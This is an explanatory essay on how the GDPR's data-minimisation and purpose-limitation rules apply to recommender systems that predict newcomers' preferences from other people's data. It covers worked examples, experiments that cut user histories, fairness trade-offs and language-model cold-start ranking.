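# Data minimisation and recommender systems that predict preferences from other people's data

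## What the data-protection rules require and how a recommender guesses about a stranger

Data minimisation is the rule that an organisation may collect and use only as much personal data as it needs for its purpose. Another rule, purpose limitation, requires the organisation to state that purpose at the start and keep to it. Both rules are part of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers nearly every company that handles information about people in the EU.

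Many of those companies run recommender systems, meaning software that picks or ranks items (videos, products, posts, adverts) for a person. The familiar kind uses an individual history, the record of what one person has watched, clicked, bought or rated. Data minimisation clearly applies there, because the company can keep a shorter record or delete it sooner. But a recommender system can also predict what a newcomer will like from population-level data, meaning patterns in the behaviour of many other people. The newcomer's own record may then be empty or nearly empty, and it is unclear how a rule about collecting less data would help them. For any such prediction, the questions are what data about the person went into it, whether the rules covered that data, and what protection the person got in the end.

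Part of the difficulty is that data-protection law developed around files on individuals. Traces of this remain in the GDPR. It applies to data processed by hand only if they belong to a "filing system", and Recital 15 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) even mentions the cover pages of files. The drafters did consider prediction, though. Under Recital 15, protection should also not depend on the technique a company uses, and Recital 24 covers techniques for "analysing or predicting her or his personal preferences, behaviours and attitudes". But Recital 24 concerns someone whom a company has tracked across the internet and then profiled, not a stranger with no track record.

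### The texts that matter

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. Information that does not relate to such a person is anonymous data, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

In its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, explains when information relates to a person and when it identifies them. Information can relate to a person in three ways. It can be about them, like a medical record. Someone can use it to evaluate or influence them, as when a garage owner reads a car's service record to judge the mechanic. Or its use can affect them, as when location data that a taxi firm gathers to plan routes also shows when a driver takes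 a break. Identifying a person means telling them apart from others in a given setting, so that they can be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. In the EDPB's example, a camera films a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both, so "the person in the black suit with the dog" identifies someone.

Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if somebody could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", taking account of cost, time and available technology. The recital excludes anonymous information from the rules, including when organisations use it for statistics or research.

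Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that involves "the use of personal data to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, in particular to predict things such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. A recommender system that scores how much a person will like a video fits this definition, provided that it uses some personal data about somebody. The evidence can come from other people, according to the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of the same national authorities. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018) describe profiling as often inferring something about an individual "based on the qualities of others who appear statistically similar". They split the work into three stages (collecting data, finding correlations in them, and applying a correlation to a person) and state that a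 company must meet the GDPR's requirements at every stage. They also call the inferences "new" personal data, which the person never provided.

According to the Working Party, a business that sorts its customers by age or gender to get an overall picture of its clientele is not profiling them, because it draws no conclusion about any one of them. The same sorting becomes profiling when the business uses it to predict something about an individual. Laws that let people switch off profiling in their feeds depend on much the same distinction.

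Article 5(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lists the principles that apply to all processing of personal data. Point (b), purpose limitation, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Point (c), data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes.

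The second principle depends on the first, since nobody can judge what data is necessary without knowing its purpose. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Asia Biega and the lawyer Michèle Finck note that regulators regard "improving user experience" as too vague to count as a purpose. They think a streaming company that wrote "provide personalised video recommendations" instead would very likely pass, and they ask what the duty to specify a purpose achieves if more precise wording is enough to satisfy it. They find the ban on reusing data for incompatible purposes much stronger in practice. For example, a company that collected an address for billing may not use it to tailor recommendations by location.

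Article 5(1)(b) makes an exception to that ban by treating further processing for statistical purposes, under safeguards, as compatible with the original purpose. A company that counts how many of its past customers watched cookery videos can fairly argue that this exception applies. The argument is much weaker once the company uses the count to decide what to show its next customer.

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) separately considers the requirements that data be relevant, limited and adequate. Relevance is the easiest to judge, since a shop that asks for a date of birth to recommend products, for example, would struggle to justify the question. "Limited" means that if a company can get similarly good results from less personal data, the surplus is probably not necessary. Adequacy may require more data,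 because a system that holds too little about an under-represented group may serve that group badly.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported that a leaked compromise draft from the member states, dated February 2026, dropped the revision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' final negotiating position on 21 October. That position also keeps the existing definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The governments still have to negotiate the package with the European Parliament, so the wording above is the law for now.

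### How a recommender system predicts what someone will like

The simplest method is popularity ranking, which counts what people watch or buy and puts the most popular items first. It needs no data about the person it serves. Biega and Finck point out that a film service could rank films by cinema ticket sales, without using any data from its own users. So a company can nearly always provide some recommendations without personal data, but personal data make them better. Popularity ranking gives everybody the same list. If one user in twelve likes a certain kind of video, that kind will seldom reach the top, and those users will seldom see it.

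Content-based matching describes each video by features such as topic, length and language, and looks for videos whose features resemble those of videos the person has already enjoyed. Somebody who finished three videos on baking bread is shown a fourth. This works even for a video that came out a minute ago, because its features are available as soon as it is.

Collaborative filtering ignores what the items are about and uses the pattern of who liked what. If people who agreed with you in the past liked something you have not seen, you will probably like it too. Biega and colleagues give the formulas for two standard versions. The first looks for a user's nearest neighbours:

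predicted rating of item *i* by user *u* = Σ sim(*u*, *v*) × (rating of *i* by *v*) ÷ Σ sim(*u*, *v*)

The sums run over the users *v* (up to 30 in their set-up) who have rated item *i* and are most similar to *u*. The similarity between two people is 1 ÷ (1 + *d*), where *d* is the average squared difference between their ratings of the items both have rated. Two people who rated the same three films and differ by 0, 1 and 1 stars have a *d* of 2/3 and so a similarity of 0.6. Ratings from more similar neighbours count for more in the prediction. If a neighbour with similarity 0.9 gave a new film five stars and a neighbour with similarity 0.3 gave it two, the prediction is (4.5 + 0.6) ÷ 1.2, or 4.25 stars.

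The second version, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers (30 of them in this case) for every user and every item:

predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u records whether this user rates generously or harshly, and b_i records whether this item tends to score high or low. The lists p_u and q_i describe the user's tastes and the item's character. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a large number when the item suits the user's tastes. The training procedure finds whatever values best reproduce the known ratings, and nobody assigns meanings to the 30 entries.

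All of these methods have trouble with cold start, when a system must recommend to a person, or recommend an item, with little or no history. For a new person, content-based matching has no past favourites to compare with, and the nearest-neighbour formula cannot compute a similarity with anyone because there are no items that both people rated. Matrix factorisation has no b_u or p_u, because it learns both from the user's ratings. If the system sets them to zero, the formula shrinks to μ + b_i, which gives everybody the same ranking with the best-liked items on top, much like popularity ranking. Popularity ranking itself works for a new person, but it fails for a new item, which has no views to count.

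Recommenders usually handle a new user by relying on information that comes with the first visit. Biega and Finck distinguish user attributes, such as gender or location, from logs of behaviour, such as searches and clicks. A newcomer has no log but does have attributes, such as a region, a type of phone and a time of day. The system can then rank items by their popularity among earlier users with the same attributes. This is still popularity ranking within a smaller group, and there is no clear threshold at which the group becomes small enough for the result to feel personal.

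### Training data, input data and the prediction

A single recommendation can involve three kinds of data, and much confusion about the law comes from running them together.

Training data are the data from which a model learns its patterns, and they come mostly from people other than the current user. Input data are what the system has about the current user at the moment of the recommendation, which may be five years of viewing history or just the region and the time of day. The third kind is the prediction about that user, such as a score for how likely they are to watch a given video to the end. In the Working Party's scheme, training data belong to the stages of collecting data and finding correlations, while input data and the prediction belong to the stage of applying a correlation to someone.

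A newcomer's first click is input data for their second recommendation, and a month later it may be training data for recommendations to someone else. Nearly everyone who uses a large service is therefore both a person it makes predictions about and one of the "other people" whose behaviour it uses to predict strangers' preferences.

### A newcomer and the dieting videos

Suppose a video app has 10,000 earlier users, and their viewing shows that 800 of them (8%) are interested in dieting videos. A segment of 2,000 used the app in the same region, on the same type of phone and at the same hour of the day, and 600 of them (30%) are interested. Among the other 8,000 users, only 200 (2.5%) are.

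A new user opens the app in that region, on that type of phone, at that hour. The app has no history for this person. Using popularity among all users, it would estimate an 8% chance that they are interested in dieting videos. Using the segment, it estimates 30%.

The app shows the newcomer a dieting video, and the newcomer watches it to the end. In this example, interested people finish such a video 80% of the time and everyone else 20% of the time. Of 100 newcomers from this segment, 30 are interested and 24 of them finish the video. Of the 70 who are not interested, 14 finish it. So 24 of the 38 people who finish are interested, and this one engagement signal (behaviour that a system treats as a sign of interest) raises the newcomer's score from 30% to about 63%. If the newcomer had skipped the video, the same arithmetic would have cut the score to about 10%.

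Without the segment, the score would start at 8%, and one finished video would raise it only to about 26%. That is below the 30% the app gave the newcomer before they had watched anything. In this example, three coarse facts combined with other people's behaviour raise the score slightly more than seeing the newcomer finish a video. The figures are invented, and a real segment may separate people far less well, but the arithmetic is ordinary.

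The table marks which of these numbers are personal data.

| Item | Whom it describes | Kind of data | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing records of the 10,000 | each earlier user | training data | yes, about those users |
| 8% overall, 30% in the segment | groups | statistic from the training data | probably not |
| 80% and 20% finishing rates | groups | statistic from the training data | probably not |
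| Region, phone type, hour | the newcomer | input data | yes, in practice |
| Score of 30% | the newcomer | prediction | yes |
| One finished video | the newcomer | input data | yes |
| Score of 63% | the newcomer | prediction | yes |

A statistic about a group can be anonymous even when applying it to one person produces personal data. The EDPB gives the example of "Green is a popular colour", which relates to nobody in particular and is anonymous. One might infer from it that a certain Connor likes green, and the statement "Connor likes green" is personal data about Connor, but the inference does not turn the general statement into personal data. In a second EDPB example, closer to a recommender, a bank finds in an anonymised set of old loans that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and applies this to a new applicant who was never in the set. The bank's conclusion concerns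 the applicant, yet the old set can stay anonymous. Likewise, "30% of this segment are interested" describes a group, but assigning that 30% to a newcomer makes a statement about that person.

The table's "Probably not" depends on how much the statistic reveals about each person in the segment. The EDPB suggests comparing what one could infer about a person with and without that person's record in the original data. Removing one interested user from the segment changes the share from 600 in 2,000 to 599 in 1,999, which is still 30% to the nearest whole number, so the statistic reveals almost nothing about that user. But in a segment of five people who all like dieting videos, the statistic would reveal each person's interest. Whether a statistic or a trained model still counts as personal data is a separate dispute. Either way, the app needs 10,000 individual records to calculate its percentages,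 and the EDPB is clear that the data-protection principles also apply to the anonymising step.

The newcomer's region, phone type and hour don't single anyone out on their own, because two thousand earlier users shared them. But to deliver a feed to one particular phone, the app needs an internet address or some identifier for the device or account. The EDPB discusses an advertising firm that receives no names or e-mail addresses, only codes derived from distinctive features of people's devices, and uses the codes to decide which adverts to show them. The EDPB regards those people as identified, because the firm tells them apart and treats them differently. An app that gives this newcomer a different feed because of a segment is doing much the same thing.

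### Two readings of the rules

On a narrow reading, data minimisation concerns only the length and detail of individual histories and how long a company keeps them. This reading comes less from legal doctrine than from attempts to make the principle measurable. Biega and colleagues, for example, define minimisation as finding the smallest number of ratings per user that keeps recommendations about as good as they would be with the full data. They count ratings only for the users whose data is being minimised, and leave out the other users whose full ratings the system learns from. In their set-up, those ratings could even come from a market with no minimisation duty. They do not claim that the law stops at histories, and they accept that the GDPR defines personal data very broadly. But on a measure of this type, the newcomer with the 30% score is a perfect result, because the number of ratings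 is zero.

This reading has some merit beyond convenience. A long record can leak, and a company can put it to new uses years later. A score computed from three attributes and then discarded leaves little to leak or reuse. If the point of minimisation is to limit such risks, a company that replaces histories with segment statistics has achieved it. But Biega and Finck think the two principles also aim to keep some balance of power between people and the companies that process their data. A company that can predict a stranger's interest in dieting has not obviously given up any power by deleting its old customers' viewing histories.

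The broad reading starts from the words "any information". On this reading, the principles cover whatever personal data a company uses about someone, including a single attribute and the score itself. The Working Party's insistence that the rules apply at all three stages of profiling supports this reading, as does *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A woman the court calls OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. As the court described it, SCHUFA's method rests on the assumption that a person's behaviour can be predicted from a group of people with comparable characteristics, which is also the logic of the dieting segment. The court noted that none of the parties disputed that this was profiling, and it repeated its settled view that any processing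 of personal data must comply with the principles in Article 5, including minimisation and purpose limitation.

The ruling should not carry too much weight here. It mainly concerned Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The court found such an effect because a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and the order of videos in a feed will rarely have an effect that serious. SCHUFA also calculated its scores from personal data about the people it scored, so the court did not have to consider someone about whom the company had almost no data. On the text of the GDPR, though, the broad reading looks clearly stronger. Its weak point is identifiability. If the app sent every phone the ranked lists for all segments and let the phone pick one, the company might never process the newcomer's region or hour, and the reading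 would have nothing to apply to.

Even where the broad reading applies, it may help the newcomer less than one would hope. The test for minimisation is then whether the app needs the region, the phone type and the hour for its purpose. It does not need them if the purpose is to show people videos, since it could rank videos by popularity, but it probably does if the purpose is "personalised video recommendations", and a regulator would have trouble asking for much less than three coarse facts. Purpose limitation could help more. If the app collected the region for billing or for choosing a language, using it to infer an interest in dieting is open to the same objection as in Biega and Finck's billing address example. On either reading, the rules do not cover the share of 600 in 2,000 if it is truly anonymous, although it accounts for the whole rise from 8% to 30%.

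## Experiments that cut users' histories from recommender systems

The GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, but it gives no method for working out how much that is. Computer scientists have tried to develop one. They measure how good a recommender system's recommendations are when it uses a person's full history, then remove records until the quality falls below a set level. They count the records that remain as necessary and the rest as surplus.

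Biega and colleagues defined two versions of this test. Under global minimisation, a company looks for the smallest number of records per user that keeps the average loss of quality within a tolerance. Under per-user minimisation, the loss must stay within the tolerance for every user. Suppose the tolerance is a 0.06-star increase in prediction error, and cutting histories to seven ratings per user raises the error by 0.01 stars for nine users and by 0.5 stars for a tenth. The average increase is 0.059 stars, so the cut passes the global test, but it fails the per-user test because of the tenth user.

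### Seven ratings instead of seventy

Biega and colleagues tried this on about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site run by researchers. Each had rated at least 45 films, about 70 on average. A random 70% of the users kept their full histories for the system to learn from. For each of the other 30%, the team hid some ratings to test the predictions against and let the system see only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 of the rest. They compared seven rules for choosing which ratings to keep, such as a random pick, the most recent, the person's favourites, or the films that most other people had rated.

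The main measure was root mean squared error, roughly the typical miss in stars, with large misses counting for more. Matrix factorisation had an error of 0.818 on full histories, 0.843 on seven random ratings (withholding about 90% of a person's data) and 0.876 on a single random rating. The nearest-neighbour method's error rose more, from 0.915 to 1.013 with seven random ratings, but only to 0.966 when the system kept ratings of the seven most widely rated films. A poor rule for choosing ratings could increase the error substantially. Matrix factorisation did worse with a person's fifteen favourite films (0.999) than with just one favourite (0.886), probably because favourites show only one end of a person's taste.

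These losses look small partly because the task is easy. Ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 stars made up 61% of the total, so a guess near the middle is seldom far off. Matrix factorisation also relies on the overall average and each film's usual score, which come almost entirely from other people. When the researchers removed these terms, along with the term for how generously the user rates, cutting histories reduced accuracy more. So some of the system's robustness has little to do with the individual's tastes.

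The overall spread of errors across users barely changed, but individual users moved within it, and some lost much more accuracy than the average. Biega and colleagues tried to explain these losses using six user characteristics, including number of ratings, variety of genres and similarity to other users. For the nearest-neighbour method, these explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses. A company that wanted to spare the worst-hit users would therefore have trouble identifying them in advance.

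Biega and colleagues report that users with low error on full data tended to lose more accuracy when their data was cut. They take this as a sign that cutting data harms underserved users most, but low error means good service, so the pattern suggests the opposite. It may not mean much either way, since users whose predictions were unusually good to begin with have more room to get worse.

### Fixing the quality and letting the history vary

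Biega and colleagues gave every user the same number of records. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, argue that this misreads necessity, since people with complicated tastes probably need longer histories than people with simple ones. They fix the quality instead. For each user with history *H*, they look for the smallest subset *I* such that

quality with *I* ÷ quality with *H* ≥ η

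where η is the share of the original quality that the system must retain. If η is 0.98, a user may lose at most 2%.

The experiments cut only input data. They trained each model on one set of people, then shortened the histories of other people who were not in its training data. The datasets were MovieLens, Netflix and the Million Song Dataset, a collection of listening records, with between 160,000 and 570,000 users each. Both models, ItemKNN and the stronger EASE, learn from the training users which items go together, then score new items for a person by how closely they relate to the items in that person's history.

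A history with hundreds of items has too many subsets to check them all, so the researchers used shortcuts. Their own method, greedy removal, starts from the full history and repeatedly drops the record whose removal reduces quality least, until any further removal would break the quality limit. Greedy forward selection builds up a set by adding the most useful record at each step. Beam search, a variant of forward selection, keeps several candidate sets at once.

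Recommendation quality is hard to measure for a single person, because a few hidden records are weak evidence of what they like. Leysen and colleagues therefore used the model's own ranking from the full history as the benchmark, so the full history always gets the top score. A shortened history scores 100% only if it produces the same top items in the same order. When 100% is required, any record whose removal changes the list counts as necessary.

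The table gives the share of users' histories that the best of these three methods had to keep.

| Data | Model | Kept at 98% quality | Kept at 100% quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | EASE | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| MovieLens | EASE | 60.8% | 98.7% |
| Million Song | EASE | 67.3% | 97.8% |
| Netflix | ItemKNN | 27.0% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens | ItemKNN | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| Million Song | ItemKNN | 49.1% | 88.2% |

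A tolerance of two percentage points reduces the necessary part of a Netflix history from nearly all of it to about half. The 98% level held up reasonably well when Leysen and colleagues compared the recommendations with records they had hidden from the system. After greedy removal had shortened the Netflix histories, EASE kept 98.2% of its score on NDCG, which measures how well a list puts the items a person likes near the top. It kept 97.2% on the share of hidden items that appeared in the top 20.

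Users with long histories could lose a larger share of their records. With EASE on Netflix at 99% quality, users with fewer than 88 records had to keep 78% of them, while users with 352 to 440 had to keep 46%. The long-history users still had more records left, since 46% of 400 is 184, over twice the longest full history in the first group. Some users' histories were much harder to cut than others of the same length. Leysen and colleagues suspect that these users have more varied or unusual tastes, but did not test this.

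Greedy removal also takes a lot of computation, about 61,000 trial rankings per person for the longest Netflix histories in that comparison. Simple rules, such as keeping the most popular items first, needed far less, but none of them cut those histories to less than 85% of their original size.

A more basic problem is that the company must hold the full history to find out which parts it does not need. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of what a company could delete than of what it could have avoided collecting. Biega and colleagues noted the same difficulty, since a real system could not directly measure the loss of quality unless it had access to the data it was supposed to do without.

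### Whose data does the work

In both experiments, the system learned from other people's complete histories, and only the people receiving recommendations had theirs shortened. In *Legal but Unfair*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues (2025) cut the training data too. They used Biega and colleagues' selection rules but assumed that 70% of users had refused to let the company store their data. They excluded those users and trained the system on shortened histories of the remaining 30%.

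With one record per person, accuracy unsurprisingly fell by more than 90% for many combinations of model and rule. The MovieLens sample had 2,500 users, so the system was learning from about 750 ratings spread over some 3,600 films. With 15 records per person, the losses were still large on MovieLens but more tolerable on Ambar, a music dataset, where keeping only people's favourites sometimes gave more accurate results than using the full data.

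The missing background users may not explain all of the difference between this collapse and the mild losses in the 2020 experiment, because the tests also differed. Biega and colleagues scored predictions only for films that the person had rated, while Bufi and colleagues made the system pick ten items from everything the person had not yet seen, which is much harder. Still, the comparison fits the way these models work, since a short history is enough to place someone among patterns that the system has already learned, but not enough for it to learn those patterns.

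This limits how much minimising input data can protect a person's privacy. The test counts a cut as successful when the system still predicts about as well as before. A company that passes the 98% test with EASE on Netflix has deleted half of each viewer's record but still knows enough to recommend nearly the same films.

The remaining records can also still identify someone. Biega and colleagues calculated the fewest films an outsider would need to know to pick out one person's profile from all the others. The average was 1.55 films with up to 100 ratings per profile, and 2.02 after a cut to three random ratings. The cut reduces the data that could leak, but it makes the records only slightly more anonymous.

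One could reasonably object that the system does not still "know" the person. If one rating does nearly as well as seventy, perhaps the seventy never revealed much, and the system was mostly predicting that people like well-liked films. This is at least partly true of the matrix factorisation results. It is a less convincing explanation of Leysen and colleagues' results, because their benchmark was the list that the model would have produced for that particular person. Biega and colleagues expect that smaller records might also give away less about other things, such as political views, but they did not test this. A company trying to protect people from such guesses might have to remove quite different records from those it would cut for film recommendations.

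### Do shorter histories harm some groups more?

Biega and colleagues worried that minority groups would need to provide more data to get recommendations of the same quality, because the system has fewer similar people to learn from. Sonboli, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this concern in *The trade-off between data minimization and fairness in collaborative filtering*. They used active learning, in which the system asks each person to rate only the items whose ratings it expects to be most useful. They applied matrix factorisation to MovieLens data from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. The system started with 0.2% of the training ratings and asked each person to rate up to ten more films per round.

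Sonboli and colleagues conclude that minimising data in this way widened the gap in accuracy between men and women, but their figures do not really support that. When the system chose its questions at random, the error was 1.048 for women and 1.031 for men at the start, a gap of 0.017, and 0.906 and 0.864 after 300 rounds, a gap of 0.042. Predictions improved for both groups but faster for men, and the gap was widest when the system had the most data.

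*Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Sonboli and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a similar experiment with three newer recommenders based on neural networks. When one of them, LightGCN, was used with a rule for asking people about the films they seemed most likely to choose, the gap between men and women on NDCG grew from 0.038 after one round of questions to 0.079 after five. Random questions produced smaller gaps, but these also grew. Li and colleagues count this against active learning as a way of minimising data, though they also observe that the disparity increased as the system collected more. Bufi and colleagues, who removed data instead of adding it, found that minimisation sometimes narrowed the differences between groups of users but reduced accuracy.

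The gap between men and women seems to come more from the uneven benefits of collecting data than from minimising it. A system with almost no data treats them more equally, but only because it gives both poor recommendations, so this finding is little comfort to anyone who wants both data minimisation and equal treatment.

Collecting equal amounts of data from each group did not equalise their errors either. When Sonboli and colleagues limited men's ratings to the number collected from women, men's final error rose from 0.853 to 0.931 while women's stayed at 0.895, so the gap reversed. On another dataset, the same step only narrowed the gap. They suggest collecting more data from the disadvantaged group instead. The GDPR's requirement that data be adequate might support this, but that group would give up more privacy for equal service.

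Checking for such gaps also requires data. Sonboli and colleagues mention an audit of REM!X, a health recommendation app that avoided collecting sensitive information about its users. The auditors found that the app could minimise data and remain accurate, but they couldn't test it for bias because they didn't know which groups users belonged to.

### The legal case that minimisation is feasible

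Biega and Finck use these experiments to answer critics who thought that large-scale data analysis had made data minimisation and purpose limitation unworkable. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, for example, argued in 2016 that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck reply that more data often brings diminishing returns, so a company can frequently lose little by giving some up. Engineers already discard uninformative data to improve their models, even when they have no interest in compliance. In 2020 Google began deleting new users' web activity by default after a set period, which suggests that businesses can do without old records too. Both principles still legally bind companies, and Biega and Finck read "limited to what is necessary" as somewhat stricter than the 1995 directive's ban on "excessive" data.

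Biega and Finck count measurement among the real obstacles to data minimisation. To decide whether a record is necessary, a company has to predict how the system would perform without it, and bad forecasts may give the company an excuse to keep more data. British and Norwegian regulators have suggested using learning curves, which plot a system's quality against the amount of data it has, but Biega and Finck found no guidance detailed enough for an engineer to follow.

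The amount of data a company can justify keeping also depends on its algorithm. Biega and Finck warn that the data minimisation rule may push companies towards methods that need more data, since those methods justify collecting it. In Leysen and colleagues' results, a company using EASE on Netflix data could defend keeping 49% of histories at 98% quality, while one using ItemKNN could defend only 27%. EASE gives better recommendations, so a company has a good reason to choose it, but a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the company chose it for that reason or to keep more data.

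Companies could also game the measurement. Biega and Finck imagine a set of records in which each item looks necessary, although a smaller set would work about as well. Greedy removal, which stops when it can't drop any single record, produces such sets. For ItemKNN on MovieLens, it kept 22.6% of histories at 98% quality, while beam search met the same target with 15.5%. A company could therefore truthfully report that it needed every record it kept, while holding nearly 50% more data than the task required.

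Another obstacle is that deleting one user's records can make the service worse for other users. If someone withdraws consent, removing their influence from a trained model may require retraining it from scratch, which costs money and energy. Biega and Finck also think that regulators lack the staff and technical means to check whether companies comply, so a company may well decide that ignoring the rules is cheaper.

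Biega and Finck suggest that training a model on many users might count as statistical processing and so escape data minimisation, while applying the model to an individual would not. The exemption for training is doubtful, because the statistical exception in Article 5(1)(b) relaxes only purpose limitation, and its safeguards, set out in Article 89, include respect for data minimisation. The suggestion also fits some systems badly, as Biega and Finck acknowledge. Matrix factorisation, for instance, uses the same ratings to train the model and to make each person's predictions. If a court accepted the suggestion, it would matter most for predictions about newcomers, because data minimisation would cover their few records but largely exempt the millions of histories used to train the model.

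### Who decides how good is good enough?

In most of these experiments, the standard is the system's own performance with all the data. If the law adopted that standard, a company could define "necessary" by its own system's accuracy, and almost any record would qualify if the threshold were 100% of full-data performance. Leysen and colleagues describe the choice of model, measure and threshold as relatively arbitrary, yet these choices determine what counts as necessary.

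The GDPR does not explicitly leave this choice to companies. It lets them state their purposes, within limits, and limits them to the data needed for those purposes. But the line between stating a purpose and deciding what it requires is easy to blur. Biega and Finck discuss writing the expected improvement into the purpose itself, for example by promising to show relevant results a certain number of places higher than the system could without personal data. This makes a vague purpose more specific, as the law requires, but it also means that the company sets its own quality target.

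It seems wrong for a company to call every record that improves its recommendations necessary, because that treats "necessary" as meaning "useful". Data that adds nothing is clearly unnecessary, but data whose loss would make the results slightly worse is a harder case. In the Norwegian regulator's view, minimisation calls for intrusions on privacy to be proportionate. On that view, a regulator could decide that avoiding a 2% drop in ranking quality doesn't justify keeping half of someone's viewing history. In litigation over Meta's advertising, the EU's highest court has also been unwilling to let the company set the limits on its data use.

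These experiments don't show whether users would notice a 2% drop, because they all replayed old records without asking users, and a measure such as NDCG only approximates satisfaction. A common standard for all companies would also be a problem, because some models are less accurate even with more data. On Netflix data, EASE scored 0.375 on NDCG with shortened histories, while ItemKNN scored only 0.324 with full ones. If a regulator required 0.375 from everyone, a company using ItemKNN could claim that it needed even more data than it already had.

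Regulators could probably accept a rough target, as they do in other fields, and a company required to publish its learning curve would at least have to defend the point it chose. But every target in these experiments sets only a minimum for how well a system must still predict after the cut, with no maximum. A language model may still make a good guess about a newcomer with no history. Protecting that person would require a limit on what the company may infer, and none of the researchers tested one.

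## Language models that recommend to people with no history

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next fragment of a text. It also learns a lot about which people tend to like which things, so it can guess the tastes of someone who has never used a service. Developers can ask a language model to rank items against a short description of the newcomer, or have a simpler program, called a text-embedding model, do the ranking. They can also train a generative recommender, which writes out a code for the item it predicts the person will choose next. Or they can use a statistical choice model, which starts with estimates of what people generally want, drawn from earlier users or a language model, and revises them after each choice.

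### Ranking items against a description

Suppose someone joins a job site and fills in a profile: a bachelor's degree in economics, nine years of work, a past job in customer service, no experience of managing people. The site puts this profile in a prompt with a numbered list of vacancies and asks a language model for the ten the person would probably like, and the model replies with the numbers of those ten, best first.

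A text-embedding model does not write anything. It turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The site computes one vector *u* for the profile and one vector *v* for each vacancy, then scores each vacancy by the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (length of *u* × length of *v*)

If vectors had only two entries, a profile at (3, 4) and a vacancy at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while a vacancy at (4, −3) would score 0. The site shows the vacancies with the highest scores.

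Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, compared the two methods without training either on the behaviour of a service's other users. They took 500 people from each dataset, hid the last three items each person had liked, and mixed these with 47 random ones. Each method then picked ten of the 50. The score is the share of the three hidden items among the ten, so random picking scores 0.20 on average.

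In the "narrow" setting, the methods saw only a profile. In the "broad" setting, they saw a few items the person had liked before, but no profile. The table gives some of the scores, including those of BM25, an old method that counts shared keywords.

| What the method knew about the person | BM25 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: age, gender, occupation | 0.202 | 0.269 | 0.247 |
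| Jobs: profile of someone with no listed work history | 0.321 | 0.283 | 0.408 |
| Jobs: profile with work history | 0.423 | 0.381 | 0.521 |
| Films: one past film | 0.388 | 0.391 | 0.465 |
| Jobs: one past job posting | 0.414 | 0.363 | 0.475 |

The better embedding models beat GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025, in nearly every test. The exception was recommending films from a profile alone, where no model did well and age, gender and occupation barely improved on chance. Adding a single past film raised the embedding model's score from 0.247 to 0.465. Profiles were far more useful for recommending jobs, presumably because a CV already describes a person's work.

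Kusano and colleagues tried to explain why GPT-4.1 performed poorly. Cutting the list from 50 candidates to 10 removed its disadvantage when it had only a profile, but not when it had past items. Giving it up to ten past items improved its results, but also improved those of the embedding models. GPT-4.1 also seemed better at identifying relevant items than at ranking them. Language models can still be useful for the task, since the strongest embedding models were trained on text that language models wrote.

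The result may also be out of date. *Training-Free LLM-Based Recommendation with Post-LLM Item Refinement Using Collaborative Signals* (2026) describes a method built on the newer GPT-5.2. The method beat the other training-free methods in all 12 comparisons and beat recommenders trained on the shopping data in 8. However, the test users were a random sample of shoppers, so this is only indirect evidence about newcomers.

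A real service has far more than 50 items, and a language model is too slow to read them all. Services use a faster program to pick a few hundred candidates, which the language model then reorders, so it cannot promote an item the program left out. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (Dong, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on art supplies, video games, news, films and restaurants. The best standard program included the right item among its 200 candidates in only 4.6% to 22.9% of cases, depending on the dataset, mainly because 32% to 91% of the right items were new and had no earlier interactions.

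The language models were not especially good at reordering either. When the researchers made sure the right item was on the list, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B was not the best on any dataset. The larger Qwen3-32B beat the best conventional method only on news, where it put the right article in the top ten 16.9% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the conventional method. These are fairly small models by current standards. Everyone in the test had appeared in the training data, so the results are more informative about new items than about new people.

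*Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (Lemdiasova and Zmanovskii, 2026) does test new people, and reports a much worse failure. Popularity ranking put at least one suitable film in the top ten for 26.8% of 500 simulated newcomers. The paper's reranker did so for 0.8%, and gave all 500 one of the same three films in first place. I would not conclude much about language models from this, because the reranker had only 22 million parameters and had learned from web searches. One of the comparison figures also looks wrong, because it implies that 50 random picks from 49,157 films included about half of the films a person liked.

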